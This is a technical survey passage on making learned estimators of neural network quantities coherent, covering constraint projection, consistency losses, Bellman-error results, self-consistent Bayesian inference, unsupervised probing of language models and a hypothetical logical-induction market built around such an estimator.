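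Suppose the estimates are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.35 for both, while the product of the first two is 0.25. A full step changes the estimates to 0.533, 0.533 and 0.283. The product is now 0.284, so the gap between it and the estimate for both has shrunk from 0.1 to about 0.001, and further steps would close it. HardNet++ takes shorter steps. Full steps in the style of HardNet can get stuck because they do not change the value of any constraint that already holds, even when reaching a solution requires it.

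Goertzen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the violation shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. The conditions include a limit on how sharply the constraints curve and a guarantee that the method never reaches a point where the violation is positive but no small change would reduce it. On a nonlinear control problem, they report that the method satisfies the constraints closely without making the solution worse. For neural network quantities, however, independence is a presumption that a later argument may overturn, so the true values may not satisfy it. In that case, hard enforcement would prevent the estimator from correcting the error.

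### Too many constraints to enforce

Projection needs a list of constraints, and for logically related events it can be infeasible to list them all. Suppose that at least two of three particular hidden units are active on every input, and an estimator gives each unit a 0.6 chance of being active. Any two of these estimates are coherent with the facts about those two units, but all three together are incoherent because the average number of active units must be at least 2 and the estimates add up to 1.8. Finger uses the same numbers in an example about three genes and a disease. Projection would raise each estimate to ⅔, but only if the list included a constraint on all three units.

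A set of n yes-or-no properties has up to 2ⁿ combinations, and stated probabilities are coherent if some distribution over the possible combinations yields all of them. Finger explains why deciding coherence is NP-complete. A positive answer is quick to check because weights on at most k + 1 combinations can reproduce k probabilities. But the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, which is the special case where every stated probability is 1. No known method solves all such problems quickly. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) describes a version that also allows products of probabilities and is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

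These results concern the worst case, and practical methods avoid writing out all the combinations. *Column generation* starts with k + 1 of them and looks for weights that reproduce the stated probabilities. If no such weights exist, it calls a logic solver to find another combination that would bring the weighted total closer, and it stops when the probabilities match or no combination helps. For a neural network, the possible combinations are those that some input produces. Finding one requires an exact verifier, and exact verifiers have not scaled to practical networks. Compiling the rules in advance has the same scaling problem, and Stoian and Giunchiglia note that the number of derived rules in their layer can grow faster than any polynomial.

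A designer therefore has to choose which constraints to enforce. Leaving some out is safe in the sense that projecting onto the rest never increases the total squared error, since the true values still satisfy them. A complete list isn't a sensible goal. The weights and the input distribution already determine each quantity, so a list of everything provable about it would determine its value as closely as proof allows, and computing that list would be as hard as the original problem.

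Projected estimates depend on which questions are asked as well as on which constraints are imposed. In the example with X and Y, projection moved the estimate of Y from 0.3 to 0.4 because the list also contained an estimate of X + Y. If the list contains only X and Y, the estimates are 1 and 0.3. The same estimator gives two values for Y depending on what else is in the list, and a trader who could deal at both values would profit from the difference. A designer can prevent this by fixing the list of quantities permanently. An estimator that predicts points and shares before it receives any question does not have this problem, since every answer comes from the same distribution.

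## Training with consistency losses

A softer approach leaves the estimator's architecture unchanged and adds a penalty, called a *consistency loss*, to its training loss whenever its estimates violate a coherence constraint. The penalty is computed from the estimator's outputs alone, so training can include networks whose true values nobody has measured. Unlike hard enforcement, it doesn't guarantee coherent estimates for any particular network, but it may let an estimator learn more from a small number of labels. The clearest evidence on this comes from related problems in reinforcement learning, Bayesian statistics and language models.

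### A penalty for each constraint

Let g be a learned estimator. For linearity, the penalty is the squared gap

L_lin = [g(aX + bY) − a·g(X) − b·g(Y)]².

Test cases are easy to construct because, if X and Y are two outputs of one network, aX + bY is the output of a network whose final-layer weights combine those of X and Y in the same proportions. Suppose g returns 0.5 for X, 0.2 for Y and 0.9 for X + Y. The gap between 0.9 and 0.5 + 0.2 is 0.2, and the penalty is its square, 0.04. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the third estimate and raising the other two, but also by shrinking all three. Halving them cuts the penalty to 0.01, and an estimator that always returns zero has no penalty. Dividing the gap by the typical size of the estimates removes the incentive to shrink them.

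If someone has proved that Y lies between l and u, a *hinge* penalty applies only outside those bounds:

L_bound = relu(l − g(Y))² + relu(g(Y) − u)².

With an upper bound of 1, a squared hinge penalty is 0.04 for an estimate of 1.2 and 16 for an estimate of 5. Unlike clipping, the hinge provides a training signal, which is stronger for the worse estimate. A designer can use both, applying the hinge to the raw output during training and clipping the estimate when it is used.

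If two networks θ and θ′ provably compute the same function, the estimator g can be trained with the penalty [g(θ) − g(θ′)]². Such pairs are easy to produce by rescaling a unit or inserting a redundant ReLU.

For iterated estimation, let Π contain the arguments in Π′ and one more. The penalty is

L_iter = [g(Y | Π′) − average of g(Y | Π) over further arguments]².

Replacing the outer G in Christiano and colleagues' rule with an actual average prevents the estimator from satisfying the equation "by fiat".

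Replacing the average in L_iter with the single estimate that follows the first proof penalizes even a coherent estimator for responding to the proof. For the sum of twenty digits, its expected penalty is 8.25, the variance of a random digit, while an estimator that ignores the proof and stays at 90 has a penalty of zero. The usual remedy is to treat the later estimate as a fixed target and adjust only the earlier one during training. Another is to draw two later estimates independently and multiply their gaps from the earlier estimate, because the expected product is the squared gap between the earlier estimate and the average.

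The average must also cover many problems. The twenty digits in the example sum to 78, an average of 3.9, and the estimates made after seeing a randomly chosen proof average 89.4. Training away the difference on this problem alone would move the first estimate from 90 to 89.4, which is closer to the truth only because the proofs reveal the answer. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to incorporate the arguments it has been given without guessing how others would change its estimate. Averaging over many such sums, with different digits, brings the target back to 90.

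### Unlabelled networks and the weight of the penalty

The full training loss adds the two kinds of error:

average of (g − true value)² on labelled networks + λ × average penalty on unlabelled networks,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Labels are the expensive part, because each one takes a great many runs of the network, whereas an unlabelled network requires only a set of weights and a few runs of the estimator.

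The penalty can carry information from labelled networks to unlabelled ones. Suppose the estimator returns the correct value, 0.399, for a single ReLU unit and 0.485 for the same unit with a redundant second ReLU. If the first network has a label, the error on that label keeps its estimate near 0.399 while the penalty pulls the second estimate towards it. If neither network has a label, the penalty pulls the two estimates towards each other, but it is as low when both are 0.485 as when both are 0.399.

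A penalty of finite weight usually leaves some violation. Suppose labelled error alone would put the probabilities of an event and its opposite at 0.6 each. Adding λ times the squared violation gives two estimates that sum to

1 + 0.2/(1 + 2λ).

The sum is 1.067 for λ = 1 and about 1.01 for λ = 10. It reaches 1, the value projection gives, only as λ goes to infinity. Since the true values satisfy every valid constraint, a large λ doesn't conflict with accuracy in principle. In practice, a heavy penalty early in training may push the estimator towards a trivial solution, such as predicting zero for everything, before it has learned much from the labels.

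For rare outputs, the penalty should compare the logarithms of the estimates, because the squared difference between estimates such as 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ is too small to affect training.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the penalty's weight, because a penalty that works on the training cases may not work elsewhere, as Min and Azizan's curve-fitting test showed. Randomly drawn test cases are mostly typical networks, so a large violation on an unusual one can go unnoticed. Because the penalty is a smooth function of the test network's weights almost everywhere, one can also search for violations by adjusting those weights to increase the penalty, then add the resulting network to the training set. This search may find networks that no real training run would produce.

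### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning has long used a form of iterated estimation. In this field, a program chooses actions by a rule called its *policy* and receives rewards. The value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s is the average total of the rewards that follow, with a reward t steps later multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is slightly below 1. The true values satisfy the *Bellman equation*

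Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ·Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the next reward and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. *Temporal-difference learning* trains an estimate of Q to agree with this equation. After each step, it compares Q(s, a) with r + γ·Q(s′, a′), which is a slightly better-informed estimate of the same quantity.

If γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the Bellman equation requires the present estimate to equal the average of the next one. This is iterated estimation, with the situation s in place of the arguments received so far. When the policy is a neural network, its value is also a neural network quantity, since it depends on the network's weights and on the environment, although estimators in reinforcement learning are usually trained for one policy at a time.

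Training an estimator on its own estimates for later situations can save data. Suppose 100 starting situations, each observed once, all lead to the same intermediate situation, from which the final reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An estimator fitted directly to the outcomes learns a value of 0 or 1 for each start, with a squared error of 0.25. Temporal-difference learning first averages all 100 outcomes to estimate the value of the intermediate situation, then assigns that estimate to every start. This reduces the expected squared error to 0.25/100, or 0.0025. The shared estimate would be wrong, however, if the outcome also depended on the starting situation.

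One could build a similar chain for a network's expected output. An estimator g would predict the average output given the first k of the input's n coordinates. This average is the expected output when k = 0, and when k = n it is the output on one known input, which takes a single run to compute. For every k below n, the estimate given k coordinates should equal the average of the estimates given k + 1, taken over random values of the next coordinate. A consistency loss would penalize violations of this equality at each step, with labels coming from runs on fully known inputs.

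Those labels are necessary because adding the same number to every estimate leaves all the gaps along the chain unchanged, so the mistake can be detected only at the end of the chain. Small gaps also accumulate. On average, the error of the first estimate equals the error of the last one plus the sum of the gaps between them, so a gap of 0.001 per step, always in the same direction, adds 0.1 over 100 steps.

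### Low Bellman error with inaccurate values

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, examined how closely this kind of consistency tracks accuracy. The *Bellman error* ε is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and the *value error* Δ is the difference between the estimated and true values. They are related by

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ × average of Δ(s′, a′).

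Errors in the same direction therefore largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, if every estimate is 1 too high, the Bellman error is 0.01. If each estimate is 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the average size of the Bellman error is about 1. It is also 1 if every estimate is 100 too high. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, over the situations that the policy visits, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error from about 0.5 to 100. In a test on a single recorded run of a simulated robot, they found estimators close to both ends of this range.

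When data are missing, an estimator can satisfy the Bellman equation on the whole dataset and still have arbitrarily large errors. Suppose all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero, and the dataset contains one step from situation A to situation B but no step from B. An estimator can set the value of A to any number C and the value of B to C/γ, and the Bellman equation will hold exactly on the data, however large C is. The same could happen to an estimator trained on the step from no arguments to one argument, if the training set never showed what followed the one-argument case.

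Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five standard tasks in which simulated robots learn to move. They took a fully trained policy for each task and estimated its values from recorded steps. Some datasets came from the policy itself, and others came from noisy versions of it that also tried random actions. They compared two ways of using the Bellman equation. *Bellman residual minimisation* adjusts both sides to reduce the gap. *Fitted Q-evaluation* holds the later estimate fixed while it trains the earlier one, and periodically replaces the fixed copy with the newly trained estimator. These are the results for the humanoid robot, with the Bellman error squared and the value error given as a fraction of the average true value:

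| Data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy itself | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Noise level 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Noise level 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

At the highest noise level, residual minimisation has a Bellman error nearly 7,000 times smaller than that of fitted Q-evaluation, but its value error is six times larger. Fitted Q-evaluation is also more accurate on every other noisy dataset, across all five tasks. Residual minimisation fails because it can lower its loss by changing the later estimate, including for situations it has no data on. The problem of replacing an average with a single later estimate does not arise, because the simulations are deterministic.

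Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the better method's success to generalisation, because it improves its estimates for situations in the dataset only if its estimates for the next situations missing from it are already accurate enough. The method therefore has to generalise well during training, which makes it sensitive to training settings. Its loss is also no better than the Bellman error as a measure of accuracy.

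When the data came from the policy itself, consistency was still a usable training signal, and residual minimisation was reasonably accurate. Among estimators trained by the same algorithm, those with lower Bellman error also tended to have lower value error, but between algorithms the ranking often reversed. A designer comparing estimators of a neural network quantity trained by different methods would therefore be unwise to choose the one with the smallest consistency violations.

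### Self-consistency in amortised inference

*Amortised Bayesian inference* resembles learned estimation even more closely, because it trains one model on many simulated problems so that the model can answer new ones immediately. A simulator turns hidden parameters h into data y, and the model must infer h from y. The *prior* p(h) is the probability of the parameters before anyone sees the data, the *likelihood* p(y | h) is the probability of the data given the parameters, and the *posterior* p(h | y) is the probability of the parameters given the data. The model outputs an approximate posterior, q(h | y).

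By Bayes' rule,

p(y) = p(h)·p(y | h)/p(h | y)

for every h. The left-hand side doesn't contain h, so the right-hand side must be the same for all parameter values. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal prior probability, and it lands heads. The true posterior is ⅓ for fair and ⅔ for two-headed, and the ratio is 0.75 in both cases. If a model instead returns ½ and ½, the ratios are 0.5 and 1. This exposes an error without anyone knowing which coin it was.

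Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, turned this into a consistency loss:

L_SC = variance over h of [log p(h) + log p(y | h) − log q(h | y)].

In the coin example, the loss is zero for the right posterior and 0.12 for the wrong one if both coins are equally likely to be drawn. Schmitt and colleagues add λ times this loss to the ordinary training loss, which is −log q(h | y) averaged over simulated pairs of h and y. They estimate the variance from a sample of parameter values, often just ten. They draw these from the model's current posterior, because the largest violations are likely to occur where the model puts most of its probability. That posterior is very poor early in training, so they start with λ at zero. In one experiment, λ was 0 for the first 5 passes through the data and 1 for the remaining 30.

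On *two moons*, a standard test whose posterior consists of two crescents, a model trained with the consistency loss on 512 simulations recovered the posterior about as well as an ordinary model trained on 4,096. The gap between its best and worst results over five training runs was also much smaller. On a time series with 160 values, Schmitt and colleagues measured the distance between the model's posterior and a reference posterior computed by a slow, reliable method. This distance fell from 0.88 without the loss to 0.78 with 5 sampled parameter values and 0.54 with 100. In a task of locating a hidden signal source, however, using more than about ten samples made little consistent difference. The loss makes training take longer but does not affect inference time.

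*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) applies the loss to data with unknown parameters, which can differ from the simulated training data. The simplest test was to infer ten unknown means, using 1,024 labelled simulations with means drawn around 0. A model trained only on these simulations failed on observations centred at 2 or beyond, where its posterior shrank to almost a single point. Adding the loss on 32 unlabelled observations centred at 3 made the posterior almost exact, even for observations further out than any of the training data. Four unlabelled observations were enough for a clear improvement, but observations from the same region as the labelled data did not give this benefit.

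They then modelled air passenger traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, again with 1,024 simulations. When they applied the loss to real data from eight of the countries, the model agreed closely with Stan, an established program for Bayesian inference, on all but one of the 15. Without the loss, the model was highly inaccurate for many of them. A similar improvement would be desirable for an estimator trained on small or random networks and then applied to large trained ones.

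The consistency loss worked so well because the prior and the likelihood were known. Mishra and colleagues prove that the true posterior is then the only one that makes the loss zero on a given set of data, so each unlabelled observation provides information about that posterior. A model that learns both the posterior and the likelihood can make the loss zero without learning anything. It can return the prior as its posterior whatever the data, and give the data the same likelihood under every parameter value, which makes the ratio constant. Labelled simulations have to rule this out. In the experiments, they did so well enough for the loss to help even when the likelihood was learned, as it was on two moons, but in the ten-means test the errors were larger than with a known likelihood.

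Most penalties for neural network quantities only relate learned estimates to each other. Linearity, for example, relates three estimates, all of which can be wrong. A constraint is more informative when one side of it can be computed. The expected output of a network with one hidden layer has an exact formula, so a penalty that requires the estimate for a deeper network to match the value for a provably equivalent one-hidden-layer network determines the answer without sampling. The chain of input coordinates also ends in outputs that can be computed with a single run of the network.

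### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have also tried training on consistency with almost no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a language model's activations indicate the correct answer to a question even when its text output is wrong. The method, *contrast-consistent search*, writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The language model processes both versions, and a *probe* converts each set of activations into a probability that the given answer is correct by taking a weighted sum and applying a sigmoid.

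Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities for the two versions. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the first part of the loss is

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]².

This alone has an empty solution, since a probe that always returns 0.5 makes it zero. Burns and colleagues therefore add

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

which is 0.25 for the constant probe and 0.01 for a probe that returns 0.9 and 0.1. Before training, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last.

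The loss stays the same if the probe swaps true and false on every question, so someone must decide which answer means "Yes". Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test set and reported the better one. This uses a very small amount of labelled information. They also describe a way to choose between the readings that in principle needs no labels, using statements joined with "and".

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had already been trained on most of the datasets), the probes answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated answers. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7 per cent. When they put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's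 accuracy stayed above 82 per cent.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) argued that consistency had little to do with these results, although they seem to show that it can replace labels. The paper proved that any way of labelling the questions "yes" or "no" corresponds to a probe with zero loss. Such a probe returns 1 and 0 for the two versions of a question labelled "yes", and 0 and 1 for one labelled "no". The labels can be correct or random, so with 600 training questions, all 2⁶⁰⁰ possible labellings have zero loss. The theorem does not show that a weighted sum of activations can produce each labelling, so the labelling that a trained probe learns depends on which features the activations contain and which of them training finds first.

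Farquhar and colleagues showed that training often finds the wrong feature. The probes were meant to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", added at random. They trained each kind of probe 50 times on activations from the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Many of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search instead identified perfectly which of the two words was present.

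A more realistic version added a sentence saying whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes learned Alice's stated opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompts described Alice's views only in general terms, so her opinion on each question had to be inferred. When the questions were about companies, almost half the probes learned to predict her opinion.

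Two standard methods that use no consistency loss behaved similarly: principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means, which here sorts the activations into two groups. Farquhar and colleagues note that, in the original experiments, a version of principal component analysis was already 97 to 98 per cent as effective as contrast-consistent search. Most of the performance apparently came from presenting each question in two versions, and the consistency loss added little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the word at the end, but that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

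An estimator of neural network quantities could fail in the same way. Suppose we train it to be confident and to give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to one. It could meet both requirements by reporting whether a network's weights are large or small, if that is the easiest feature to detect.

### Replacing labels with a pretrained model

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a much stronger requirement to consistency. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation*, searches for a set of labels such that a pretrained language model can predict each label from all the others. This is *mutual predictability*. The method gives a set of labels the score

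α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels, each given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α is usually between 20 and 50. The contradictions come from simple rules. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A.

The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label that the model rates most probable given the other labelled examples, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the new labels if they raise the score, and occasionally even if they don't, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues found that penalising contradictions in the score still left many of them, so the search repairs each contradictory pair by trying all the consistent combinations of labels and choosing the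 one with the highest score. This lets a correct new label overturn earlier wrong ones.

Wen and colleagues then trained the pretrained model on the resulting labels and compared it with the same model trained on correct labels, or on labels from human annotators where those were the available standard:

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on supplied labels |
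|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Identifying true statements | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

Most of the improvement came from mutual predictability. The rules against contradictions served mainly to stop the search from giving every example the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but uninformative. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules, the search nearly always did this on the task of choosing the better response. It seldom did so on the task of identifying true statements, where accuracy fell only moderately.

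The information about the right answer came from the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The language model does not connect mentioning the sun with a poem's quality, and the method did no better than guessing. Their other tasks involved concepts that a language model learns from ordinary text.

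*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation for why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and treats it as a form of *regularisation*, a preference among explanations that fit the labels equally well. A large model can fit a small set of labels in many ways, most of which fail on new cases. Maximising coherence selects the behaviour that is easiest to describe given what the pretrained model already contains. On this account, the coherence step uses no labels, but training as a whole is *semi-supervised* because it combines labelled and unlabelled data.

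Mishra and colleagues reject the term "regularisation" for their own loss because, when the likelihood is known, the loss leads to the correct posterior and adds no further preference. Their loss gets its information from an equation with known terms, whereas internal coherence maximisation gets it from a model trained on vast amounts of text. An estimator of neural network quantities that starts from random weights has neither source. It would need measured values from networks that take little compute to sample, or constraints that link its estimates to quantities that can be computed exactly. Pretraining on other facts about networks might eventually provide a useful preference, as pretraining on text does for internal coherence maximisation, but only for quantities related to those facts.

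## Coherence through betting in logical induction

Projection and consistency losses enforce only the constraints that a designer thought to list. Betting removes the need for a list because traders search for inconsistencies, and the estimator adjusts its prices until no trader can profit from them indefinitely. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. The algorithm contains no rule about linearity or sums of probabilities, but its estimates become coherent because any lasting incoherence would let some trader keep profiting.

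The ordinary ban on arbitrage is too strict for an estimator with limited computing power. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is 7. The axioms of arithmetic determine whether φ is true, so a coherent reasoner must give it probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, even if nobody has computed the digit. If a reasoner gives φ a probability in between, anyone who has computed the digit can take money from it. The same problem arises for the claim that a certain network's average output exceeds 0.4, since the weights and the input distribution already determine the answer. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore rule out only unlimited profits, and only by traders with limited computing time.

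### Sentences, prices and traders

On each day n of the market, a slow *deductive process* outputs a finite list Dₙ of proven sentences, including all those on earlier lists. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The estimator posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, so the price serves as a probability.

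A *trader* is a program that produces a set of orders each day. It is *efficient* if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Its orders have the form

Tₙ = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)),

where each φᵢ counts as 1 or 0 and ξᵢ is the number of shares bought, which is negative for a sale. Each bracket is the profit on one share. For example, a trader might compare the price of φ with the price of "not not φ" and trade as many shares as the difference between them. If the prices are 0.4 and 0.5, it buys 0.1 of a share in φ and sells 0.1 of a share in the other. The payoffs cancel, so it keeps 0.01.

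The numbers ξᵢ may depend on today's prices, but only continuously. Garrabrant and colleagues explain this requirement with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. A trader that buys it below 0.5 and sells it otherwise trades at every price, so its order is never zero. A continuous order that is positive at low prices and negative at high ones must be zero somewhere in between. Continuity also lets the market price such sentences. If each day has a new one that is true exactly when its price that day is below 0.8, the prices converge to 0.8.

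Garrabrant and colleagues decide whether a trader has beaten the market by valuing its holdings in every *plausible world*, meaning every assignment of true and false that propositional logic allows given the list so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a *logical inductor*.

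Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent 4.5, and its shares are still worthless in some plausible world. From day 10, each share is worth 1 in every plausible world. The trader's ten shares then cost 5 and are worth 10, and its profit grows by 0.5 each further day without limit, although it never risked more than 4.5.

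A bet can also pay off even if the sentences in it are never proved or disproved. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in φ at 0.2 and ten in ψ at 0.3, for a total of 5. If the list then includes a proof that at least one of the two is true, the holdings are worth at least 10 in every plausible world. This matters for neural network quantities because people can often prove how two quantities are related without being able to compute either one.

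### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm's three parts are Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker. Budgeter scales down each trader's orders so that its total losses stay within a budget b in every plausible world. Earlier gains let a trader stake more. If a trader can lose only 3 more in some world and its orders could lose 12 there, Budgeter cuts all of them to a quarter of their size.

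TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders into one. It runs the k-th trader with every whole-number budget b, multiplies the resulting orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and adds them up, bringing in one more trader each day. The copy with budget b can lose at most b, so the firm's total losses cannot exceed the sum of b·2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which is 2. If any trader gains without limit, the firm does too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position.

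MarketMaker reads the firm's orders as a function of the day's prices and looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Consider the rule

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares bought)).

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm places no order for a sentence unless it is buying at a price of 1 or selling at a price of 0, and neither trade can make a profit. MarketMaker searches for rational prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n in any world. The firm's total gain therefore stays below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so it cannot exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader can.

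Logical induction learns because traders' profits and losses change their influence on prices. Suppose one trader buys 2·(0.7 − p) shares of a sentence at price p and another buys 0.4 − p shares. Their orders cancel at p = 0.6, a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.4. If similar sentences keep turning out false, the first trader loses money to the second until Budgeter shrinks its orders, and the price of the next such sentence moves towards 0.4.

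### Which coherence properties follow

The price of every sentence converges, because a trader could profit forever from a price that kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that provable sentences have price 1, disprovable sentences have price 0, and the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the prices of φ and ψ if they cannot both be true.

A coherent limit is not much use on its own, since an estimator could return nonsense for each claim until a proof arrived and then copy the result. Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors do better. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be theorems that a program can write down quickly, however hard they are to prove. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof of φₙ appears on the list long after day n. In one example, a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers every input. For large n,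 the day-n price of the claim that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2 is near 1. The day-n prices of the three separate outputs also approach a sum of 1, though the actual output may still be unpredictable. If the digits of π are hard to predict, each claim that some late digit is a 7 gets a price near 0.1.

Logical inductors also trust their own later prices. Let Eₙ(X) be the day-n estimate of a quantity X, and let f(n) be a later day. Then for any quickly generated sequence of quantities X₁, X₂, …,

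Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(E_f(n)(Xₙ)),

where the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. This closely resembles iterated estimation, with the proofs and computing time available by day f(n) in place of extra arguments. Betting also supplies a reason for the equality to hold. Suppose X costs 0.4 today, and a contract that pays tomorrow's price of X costs 0.6. A trader can buy X and sell the contract, which brings in 0.2. Tomorrow it sells X and hands over the proceeds to settle the contract.

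### Why a violation of linearity makes a trader rich

For a quantity X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues define the estimate on day n as the average price of n claims:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n)·[Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)].

A trader can buy this estimate as a bundle of 1/n of a share in each claim. The bundle pays X, rounded up to a multiple of 1/n. For example, if X is 0.6 and n is 10, six of the ten claims are true and the bundle pays 0.6.

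Let X and Y be the average outputs of two units in a network and let Z be their sum, which we assume is also at most 1. Suppose that on day 100 the estimates are 0.2 for X, 0.3 for Y and 0.6 for Z. A trader sells the bundle for Z at 0.6 and buys the bundles for X and Y for a total of 0.5, which leaves it with 0.1. It can lose at most 0.01 to rounding when the bundles pay out, so it makes at least 0.09 whatever the network computes.

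The profit is certain only once the list includes the proof that Z = X + Y and its consequences for these shares. Until then, there may be a plausible world in which Z is 1, X and Y are 0, and the trade loses 0.9. The trader therefore waits for each trade to become safe before making the next, which limits its total losses. If a gap of 0.1 keeps returning, on these quantities or on new ones each day, its gains grow without limit. Its orders must also vary continuously with prices, so it can start trading at a gap of 0.05 and build up to a full bundle at 0.1. A similar trader exists for every size of gap, so in a logical inductor the gap must shrink to zero.

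### Coherence without a deadline

None of this guarantees coherence on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, for example by setting every price on the 23rd day to zero. A finite record of prices therefore cannot show whether a market meets the criterion. Early prices can be very incoherent. In one of their illustrations, the price on day 17 is 0.12 for "φ and ψ" but only 0.01 for ψ, so the probability of φ given ψ would be 12 if they did not cap it at 1.

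No program can compute how long coherence takes in general. Suppose one could compute, for every provable sentence and every margin ε, a deadline after which the price stays above 1 − ε. We could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, in parallel, for a margin whose deadline the price has missed. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to a number below 1, so it must miss the deadline for some small margin. One of the two searches would therefore always succeed, which would decide provability for every sentence, and this is known to be impossible. The argument doesn't rule out a useful bound for a narrower class of sentences, such as those about averages over a finite set of inputs, which a computer can always settle by brute force.

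The algorithm is also far too slow to run. With only 20 sentences there are about a million truth assignments, and a search over prices in steps of 0.1 has 11²⁰ combinations, or nearly 10²¹. In addition, the thousandth trader on the list has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so earlier traders that disagree with it can outweigh it for an extremely long time, however good its method is. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

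### A smaller market for neural network quantities

*Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as a precise account of how an agent with limited computing power could revise its confidence as proofs arrive. Work on ordinary prediction markets, where people bet on events, is more practical. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) includes simulations with traders who cannot lose more than their budgets, and the market still converged to the traders' belief. This result is useful for a budgeting rule, although a market can converge to a false belief.

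The following design for neural network quantities is hypothetical, with no theorem or experiment behind it. A learned estimator g replaces MarketMaker, a handful of learned critics replace the endless list of traders, and exact computations replace the deductive process. One round of training would go like this:

1. Draw a network and a set of questions about it, and let g post a price for each quantity.
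2. Let each critic read the weights and the prices and choose its bets, within its budget.
3. Settle the bets that an exact computation can settle at low cost, and update the critics' budgets.
4. Adjust g to reduce the critics' profits, and adjust the critics to increase them.

Several kinds of bet can be settled without measuring the quantities by brute force:

| Bet | What settles it |
|---|---|
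| Buy X and Y, sell X + Y | Nothing further, since the payoffs cancel |
| Buy one network's average output, sell that of an equivalent network | A proof that the two networks compute the same function |
| Buy or sell the average output of a network with one hidden layer | The exact formula |
| Sell a probability priced above its proven upper bound | A verifier |

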